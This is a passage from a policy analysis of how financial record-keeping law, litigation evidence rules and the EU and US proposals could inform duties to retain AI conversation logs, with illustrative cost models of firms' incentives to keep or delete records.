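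The SEC first proposed to abolish the outside party's role, but kept it as an option. An outside party is a stronger safeguard against a hostile firm than an executive, whose salary depends on the firm.

Many brokers rent their servers from cloud companies, which told the SEC that they could not make the traditional promise because the broker controls the records. A cloud company can now promise instead to help regulators, and any trustee winding up a failed broker, examine and copy the records "within its ability", and not to obstruct them. This option is available only if the broker can reach its records without the cloud company's help.

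An AI law could use this arrangement for banks that store their own conversations. But a cloud company that holds only encrypted text could not give the ombudsman readable records, so an outside party would also need the key, or enough shares of a split key.

### Recorded calls in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, has applied since January 2018. Under Article 16(7), firms must record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders, even if no trade follows. They must tell clients in advance that they are being recorded, and keep the records for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks.

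Under MiFID II, clients can also request a copy, but Rule 17a-4 does not give them that right. The US rule mentions recordings of telephone calls only where a separate law on swaps, a type of derivative, requires a firm to keep them. MiFID II would not cover the mortgage customer's question because a mortgage is not an investment, but a similar right would let her get the assistant's answer from the bank without going to the ombudsman first.

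MiFID II also requires firms to take reasonable steps to stop staff from handling client orders on private devices that the firm cannot record. US regulators spent several years punishing firms for failing to control the same practice.

### Messages that never reached the archive

In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities admitted that its employees, including senior supervisors, had discussed business by personal text message, WhatsApp and private e-mail for almost three years. The firm preserved none of these messages, and it acknowledged that this had deprived SEC investigators of evidence, in some cases permanently. It paid the SEC $125 million, and it and two affiliates paid $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives.

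On 27 September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms, and the CFTC announced penalties of more than $710 million against 11 institutions, in both cases over "off-channel" messages. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* names Morgan Stanley, LPL Financial, Ameriprise and Raymond James among the other firms fined for the same reason.

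The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year, an average of about $24 million per action, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Adding the CFTC penalties from 2021 and 2022 brings the total to more than $3 billion.

The firms kept official e-mails in write-once storage, but staff also discussed business on their phones, and those messages never entered the archives. The archives could therefore have passed every integrity check despite missing them. Similarly, if a bank records every prompt that employees type into its approved AI tool, some may use a chatbot on their own phones instead, and the bank's log would not show it.

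The SEC's enforcement priorities changed in 2025. That January, under its outgoing chair, Gary Gensler, it brought nine more off-channel actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* (2026). Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, signalled that he would not maintain the focus on record-keeping. In April 2026 the SEC criticised its own earlier cases, writing that they had "identified no direct investor harm". But it did not undo them, and it had already refused to modify the settlements of several firms that asked for the milder terms others had later obtained, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

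The criticism is partly fair, since many of the missing messages were probably trivial and the penalties were large. But the lack of identified harm is weak evidence that there was none, because investigators would have looked for it in the missing messages. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the penalties made firms work harder at keeping records. This is plausible, but it is an opinion and doesn't measure how many messages firms now preserve.

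In July 2026, SEC Rule 17a-4 still required brokers to keep their business communications for three years, so a later SEC chair could resume the penalties without writing a new rule.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Under Rule 17a-4, each firm holds its own records. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) instead collects orders for US shares and options from every broker and exchange in a single database.

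For decades, the SEC sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper when it wanted to know who had traded what. An electronic version followed in the late 1980s, and separate audit trails for parts of the market came later. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators took almost five months to publish a full account. *Government in the Dark*, by the securities industry trade group SIFMA, traces the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to that day.

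The SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the database in 2012. They reported in July 2024 that it was fully implemented, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

Brokers and exchanges report each step in an order's life to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), including when a broker receives, sends, changes or cancels the order. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report the transfer, so if one leaves it out, the other's report has no match. The CAT can therefore expose some missing records that a check of one firm's log would not.

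The SEC greatly underestimated the size and cost of the system:

| | Estimate in 2016 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 14.6 trillion | 109 trillion in 2022, 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Cost per year | $55.8 million | Budgets of $248 million for 2025 and $156 million for 2026 |

Much of the growth came from options. The median number of options quotes per day rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Most quotes never lead to a trade, and to save money, exchanges proposed leaving out quotes from options market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell.

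On an average trading day in 2024, the CAT took in about 611 billion events. That is roughly 170 times as many as the provider behind the mortgage assistant would log in a year, so the number of AI conversations would not prevent central collection. A conversation takes up far more space than an order, but its content is a greater difficulty than its size.

#### The fight over personal data

The original plan required the CAT to hold investors' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and Social Security numbers. A thief who obtained all this could have seen who traded which shares and used the personal details for fraud. The American Securities Association (ASA), another trade group, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The New Civil Liberties Alliance objected to the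 collection itself, arguing that Congress never authorised a central record of every investor's trades (National Law Review, *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order*).

The SEC removed the personal data in stages:

- March 2020: it exempted the exchanges from collecting individuals' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers.
- February 2025: it added the names, addresses and years of birth of individuals in the United States.
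- January 2026: it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign individuals and to companies, and let the exchanges delete names and addresses already in the database.

Regulators can still identify a trader in other ways, including through the electronic successor to the blue sheets. They can find a suspicious pattern in the CAT, then ask the broker who was behind it. This takes longer, but a thief who breaks into the CAT no longer gets a list of names.

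The same remedy would work less well for AI conversations. A stock order has fixed fields, so an operator can delete the name and keep the price, the time and the number of shares. But a customer who asks an AI model about repaying her mortgage after a divorce may identify herself in the question. OpenAI's first attempt to remove personal details from 20 million chats made them unusable as evidence.

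SIFMA also objects that the SEC has used CAT data to support major new rules, a purpose SIFMA considers very different from market surveillance. A central archive of AI conversations would also attract uses beyond its original purpose, since police, tax authorities and researchers could all find it useful.

#### Who pays for it, and who controls it

The main court challenges have been about money. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that effectively left brokers and their customers to pay for the database, according to Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025). The ASA and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the plan as "arbitrary and capricious" but left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

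The exchanges proposed a revised funding model that September, and the SEC (2026) approved a modified version on 16 March. The ASA and Citadel challenged that order too. SIFMA supported them, as did 12 members of Congress in a brief (Cotton, 2026).

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule, take control of the database from the 29 exchanges and associations, and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same data. Nasdaq, Cboe, Citadel, FINRA and SIFMA had supported funding by Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027, so the current arrangement remains in place for now.

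The proposal would also require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. Clocks used only for manual orders and certain allocation reports could be off by up to one second. Firms would have to check the clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. A similar rule for banks and AI providers would help an ombudsman work out the order of events when two companies have records of the same conversation.

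The CAT gives mixed results as a test of central collection. It took 12 years and cost several times the estimate, and the SEC decided to remove the names only after a long dispute. But the SEC describes it as the only source of order-level data across all markets, and even its new plan would preserve the collection. That suggests regulators find the data useful, though it doesn't show how much misconduct the database has uncovered.

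Regulators need the contents of the orders in one place because manipulation can span several exchanges. An AI regulator could make the same argument about an attacker who splits a cyberattack among five providers. The ombudsman in the mortgage dispute doesn't need a central database because he or she is looking for a single record.

### Prompts and AI-written messages

US securities regulators have not written retention rules specifically for AI, according to a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers covered in August by PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panel thought that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work, and PYMNTS adds that enforcement has already begun on that basis.

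FINRA has moved in the same direction without creating a new duty. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, it told firms to address model reliability and data integrity if they use generative AI to supervise staff, for example by reviewing e-mails. It made generative AI a separate topic for the first time in its 2026 oversight report, and its guidance suggests that firms store prompts and outputs.

The general wording of Rule 17a-4 settles some cases but not others. A broker's use of AI would probably fall under it as follows:

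| Material | Does the broker have to keep it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant's reply to a customer | Yes, as a business communication |
| An e-mail that an adviser sends after editing an AI draft | Yes, in the version sent |
| An AI summary of a meeting that staff circulate | Yes, as an internal communication, if it concerns the firm's business |
| Drafts that the adviser discarded | Probably not |
| The adviser's prompt | Unclear, because the rule covers communications and doesn't mention instructions to software |
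| A filter's decision to block a reply | Unclear, for the same reason |

WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) notes that the audit trail need not cover versions of a record that the firm is not otherwise required to keep. Suppose an adviser asks an AI model to draft an e-mail about a fund, and the draft correctly mentions the exit fee. She deletes that sentence and sends the rest. Her firm has to keep the misleading e-mail, but it might lawfully discard the draft that showed she had seen the correct information. A regulator that wants records of how staff use AI would have to name prompts and drafts explicitly in its rules.

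### What an AI law could borrow

The most useful feature of the broker rules is that a missing record is itself an offence. The SEC did not have to prove what J.P. Morgan's lost messages contained, or that anyone had lost money. Under a similar rule for AI, the bank could be penalised if a customer had a receipt for a reply and the bank could not produce that reply. Without that rule, the ombudsman would have to decide what to infer from the missing record.

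A regulator could require someone outside the firm to hold a commitment to its records, which Rule 17a-4 does not. Brokers already have to run a compliant storage system and name someone who will give regulators access to it, so sending a signed tree head to an outside custodian each evening would add little work.

The broker rules depend on licensing. Brokers must register before they can do business, and regulators can inspect their records and ultimately exclude them from the market. But anyone can download an open AI model and run it without telling a regulator. A duty to keep records would therefore do little about a criminal group that runs its own model, and would be easiest to enforce against companies that already need a licence for their main business, such as banks, insurers and hospitals.

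Brokers' records also differ from most AI conversations. An order is a deliberate act in a public market, and a broker's letter is a message the firm has chosen to send. People use a chatbot to try out ideas, ask about symptoms or draft letters they never send. The mortgage assistant's answer, given on the bank's behalf, closely resembles a broker's letter, and there is a strong case for making the bank keep it. But the same customer's conversation with a general chatbot about whether to leave her husband has no counterpart in a broker's archive, and Rule 17a-4 is not a reason to store it.

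## Why firms avoid keeping records, and what changes that

US brokers keep their messages because regulators can punish them for any that are missing. Most companies that run or use AI models face no such penalty, and they have several reasons to keep as little as possible. A record can prove the company was at fault. A court can order the company to hand it over, as happened with OpenAI's chats, and a thief can steal it. Retention also puts off business customers, as Anthropic's 30-day rule did. Storage is cheap, but a company with a large archive has to pay people to secure it, search it and review it for each lawsuit.

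Engineers need recent logs to trace faults, but a company can delete logs after 30 days and keep nearly all of that benefit. Deleting them is usually legal. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the US Supreme Court observed that companies commonly adopt deletion policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. The Court saw nothing wrong with a manager telling staff to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances.

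### What the choice costs

The following figures are invented. A firm has a 2 per cent chance each year of a serious incident involving its AI system. If it keeps records, they show it was at fault in half of all incidents and clear it in the other half. Each incident where it is shown to be at fault costs it $50 million. Keeping the records costs $0.2 million a year. If it keeps none, nobody can establish what happened, and it settles every case for $10 million.

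With records: 2% × 50% × $50 million + $0.2 million = $0.7 million a year

Without records: 2% × $10 million = $0.2 million a year

The firm saves $0.5 million a year by keeping no records. Of this, $0.2 million is the cost of holding them. The other $0.3 million is compensation the firm avoids paying to victims, who receive an average of $25 million per incident with records and $10 million without.

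Now suppose that courts treat missing records as proof of fault:

Without records: 2% × $50 million = $1 million a year

Keeping records is now cheaper by $0.3 million. But a court may not always reach that conclusion. If missing records lead to a finding of fault with probability q, and the firm otherwise settles for $10 million, going without costs:

2% × ($50 million × q + $10 million × (1 − q)) = $0.2 million + $0.8 million × q

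This exceeds $0.7 million only if q is above 62.5 per cent. A rule that courts applied in half of cases would not change the firm's choice, unless claimants used the threat of it to demand larger settlements.

Careful firms have more reason to keep records voluntarily. If settlements cost $20 million instead of $10 million, keeping records would be cheaper than not keeping them for any firm whose records proved it at fault in fewer than a fifth of incidents.

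### Rule 37(e) and Google's chats

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. A court can act only if:

- the party should have kept the information because a lawsuit was under way or expected;
- it did not take reasonable steps to do so;
- nobody can restore or replace the information through further exchange of evidence.

If the loss harmed the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing material. The harshest measures require proof that the party that lost the evidence intended to deprive its opponent of it. The court may then presume that the material was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against that party.

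This version of the rule took effect in December 2015. Several federal appeals courts had accepted negligence as enough to presume that lost evidence was unfavourable, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature. The committee that drafted the new version rejected that standard because evidence lost through carelessness might have helped either side. According to the committee's notes, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, the rule does not apply to information lost before a duty to preserve it arose. That duty comes from earlier court decisions, and Grimm (2015), then a federal judge, stressed that the rule does not create one.

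Suppose the bank with the mortgage assistant were in the United States and deleted conversations after 30 days. When the customer complained eight months later, the bank would already have deleted hers, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, so Rule 37(e) would not apply and the bank's expected costs would stay at the lower figure. If the bank had zero data retention and stored nothing itself, it would have had nothing to preserve. But if she had complained on day 20, the bank would probably have had to stop the deletion. If hundreds of other customers had already complained about the same wrong answer, a court might decide that the bank should have expected a lawsuit and kept all conversations about the fee.

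The duty to preserve evidence does not depend on a law that requires logging. Robinson (2026) makes this point about the EU's postponed rules in *When the agent becomes a witness*, noting that moving the deadline did not delay litigation.

Google's internal chats show how the rule works in practice. Google typically deleted employees' chats after 24 hours. App users, the developer Epic Games and many US states sued Google over its app store, and in April 2021 the plaintiffs asked why it had handed over so few chats. That October, Google replied that it had not suspended the automatic deletion when the litigation began, according to eDiscovery Today's *Google Sanctioned for Google Chat Spoliation* (2023). It had left employees to decide which chats to keep.

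In March 2023 Judge James Donato ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs for raising the issue of the missing chats. Fox Business' *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages* quotes his finding that the chats were "lost with the intent to prevent" their use in litigation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) noted that he made this finding after an extensive inquiry and a hearing with witnesses. Donato also let the jury in Epic's case assume that the missing chats were unfavourable to Google, and the jury found for Epic in December 2023.

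Two other judges criticised Google but did not punish it for the deletions. In August 2024 Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. He declined to impose sanctions because the government had won without the deleted chats, according to Above the Law's *Maybe Don't Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject To Lit Hold* (2024). In the advertising technology case, Leonie Brinkema said Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", but she too ruled for the government on the available evidence, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports.

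Advertisers in a separate lawsuit asked a New York court in May 2025 to let them seek a similar presumption. Google answered that they were too late and could not show that any relevant evidence was lost, according to MLex's *Google opposes adverse inference in US advertisers' monopolization suit* (2025). The second argument is hard for claimants to rebut because they have to explain the importance of messages they have never seen. In its notes, the committee recognises this problem and lets judges decide who has to prove the harm.

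Deleting messages did not stop Google from losing all three of the cases that Donato, Mehta and Brinkema heard. Those losses do not show that deletion is a bad strategy, because any lawsuits that the missing messages discouraged would have produced no rulings. An AI company that deletes its records before anyone complains is also in a safer position than Google, which kept deleting after the lawsuits had begun.

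### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive allows courts to draw conclusions from a company's failure to disclose evidence, without proof that the failure was intentional. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which EU countries had to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless.

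A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The claimant still has to prove the damage and its link to the defect, though other presumptions in the directive can help establish the link.

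This resembles the second version of the cost model, but the duty covers only evidence that the company has at its disposal. A company that never kept a log may be able to comply by disclosing nothing. Another presumption partly closes this gap, because a court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without legally required logging. The AI Act will impose that logging requirement on high-risk AI, starting in December 2027 at the earliest.

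The time limits for suing are also much longer than the minimum period for keeping logs. The AI Act sets that minimum at six months, but a claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the manufacturer's liability usually lasts ten years. Suppose an AI system sets the dose of an insulin pump and injures a patient, who sues two years later. The manufacturer may have lawfully deleted the log by then, and courts have yet to decide whether that counts as a failure to disclose.

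The directive would not help the mortgage customer, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, but not a purely financial loss such as a repayment fee.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on a company's fault. Under the European Commission's 2022 draft, courts could have ordered companies to disclose and preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Even this directive would probably not have given the mortgage customer access to her bank's records, because the bank's assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

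### The Justice Department memorandum

On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum telling federal prosecutors how to assess compliance at companies that develop or use AI. He issued it in coordination with a Justice Department task force created the month before. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the task force as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

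According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct* (Robinson, 2026), a DOJ memorandum instructs prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and AI systems did. For people, this includes their instructions, decisions and warnings. If a company chose zero data retention, prosecutors should consider whether that choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. The memorandum's sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

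According to its cover page, the memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It also requires no particular method of record-keeping, so a company doesn't need a tamper-evident log. But a company whose only evidence is a file that its own administrators can rewrite may struggle to persuade a prosecutor that its account is reliable.

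Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges and what penalty to seek, so missing records can count against the company. But under the memorandum, weak controls do not necessarily prove criminal intent, and prosecutors may credit a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct.

The effect on the invented firm would be modest. Suppose one in ten of its serious incidents led to a federal investigation, and missing records added $50 million to the average penalty. Going without records would then cost another $0.1 million a year (2% × 10% × $50 million), for a total of $0.3 million, which is still less than the $0.7 million cost of keeping them.

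A bank that chose zero retention at the provider would have a good answer to the prosecutors' question if it stored the conversations in its own cloud account, but it would have to justify storing nothing anywhere. It is less clear how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted records to comply with privacy law, and Robinson lists this among the points to watch. The task force may also revise the memorandum. The Department of Justice's press release (2026) presented the guidance as a way to encourage safe adoption of AI and did not mention records or retention.

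Under an existing federal law, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not yet begun. But the prosecutor has to prove intent, which is difficult if a program deletes every conversation after 30 days.

Civil regulators may add some pressure to keep records. Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) calls audit logs and similar records "the primary defense" against the Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers. The law firm reasons that the commission could treat a company as acting unfairly for promising AI controls it could not demonstrate. This is the firm's prediction, and it applies most clearly to companies that make such promises.

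### Safe harbours, insurers and buyers

A safe harbour is a rule that reduces a company's liability if the company meets certain conditions. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. A similar law could halve damages for AI companies that send commitments to an outside custodian on time and hand over the matching records when a dispute arises.

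The table applies several rules to the invented firm:

| Rule | Yearly cost with records | Yearly cost without records |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $0.7 million | $0.2 million |
| Missing records always lead to a finding of fault | $0.7 million | $1.0 million |
| Missing records lead to a finding of fault half the time | $0.7 million | $0.6 million |
| Damages halved for firms with records | $0.45 million | $0.2 million |
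| Damages halved, and missing records lead to a finding of fault half the time | $0.45 million | $0.6 million |
| A 10 per cent yearly chance of an inspection, with a $10 million fine for missing records | $0.7 million | $1.2 million |

The safe harbour alone would not persuade this firm to keep records. Even if it removed all liability, holding the records would cost the firm $0.2 million, the same as its total cost without them. But the safe harbour would work if combined with a presumption that is too weak to succeed by itself. Victims would then receive an average of $12.5 million per incident, which is half what they would receive with full damages but more than the $10 million settlement.

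A fine for missing records does not depend on an incident or a lawsuit. If the fine were $24 million, the average penalty in the SEC's off-channel cases, a yearly chance of detection of about 2.1 per cent would make up the $0.5 million difference.

Another kind of safe harbour limits how authorities can use a record. US aviation rules, for example, bar the Federal Aviation Administration from using cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. A similar rule would do little for the invented firm, because its largest expense is compensating victims. If the law also barred victims from using the records, it would defeat the purpose of keeping them in a case like the mortgage dispute.

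Insurers have mixed interests in good record-keeping, though they are often expected to demand it. If an insurer covered all of the firm's payments to victims, it would pay an average of $25 million per incident with records and $10 million without. It would have no financial reason to offer a discount for record-keeping unless the records helped to prevent incidents or expose false claims. An insurer might value records more if they helped it decide which companies to cover and at what price. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, so some companies will need separate cover with its own conditions.

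Large buyers can demand records without a new law. A government department could refuse to pay for answers that arrive without a valid receipt, and require the provider to send tree heads to a custodian the department chooses. The invented firm would accept these terms if the contract earned it more than the extra $0.5 million a year. The EU's model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI already include automatic logging for high-risk systems. But a private buyer might not want such a clause, because the records could prove the buyer's own mistakes.

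### The risk of keeping too much

Pressure to keep records can lead companies to keep everything. A company's lawyer cannot know which conversation a prosecutor will ask about in three years, so the safest advice may be to store them all. The company would avoid a penalty, but its users would bear much of the risk of theft and exposure.

The committee that revised Rule 37(e) found that parties had spent too much effort and money preserving data because they feared severe sanctions. It limited the harshest sanctions to deliberate destruction partly because of this. A law that treated every missing AI conversation as proof of fault would bring back the same fear.

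Lawmakers could limit the duty to high-risk uses, where a wrong decision can do the most harm. A hospital would then have to keep records of an AI system that recommends treatment, but not of one that drafts its newsletter. But ordinary uses can also cause expensive mistakes, as the mortgage assistant did.

Alternatively, the law could require only salted commitments for most uses and leave companies free to delete the text. Suppose this costs the invented firm $20,000 a year, and half of all victims have kept the text and the salt. Those victims can prove what the system told them, so their cases cost the firm an average of $25 million. The others settle for $10 million:

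2% × (50% × $25 million + 50% × $10 million) + $0.02 million = $0.37 million a year

This is $0.17 million more than keeping nothing, compared with $0.5 million more for full records. To make compliance cheaper, courts would have to find fault in only about 21 per cent of cases with missing commitments, compared with 62.5 per cent under a duty to keep full records. The lighter duty is therefore easier to enforce as well as less intrusive, but it protects only people who keep their own copies, so the law could also require companies to offer users a copy.
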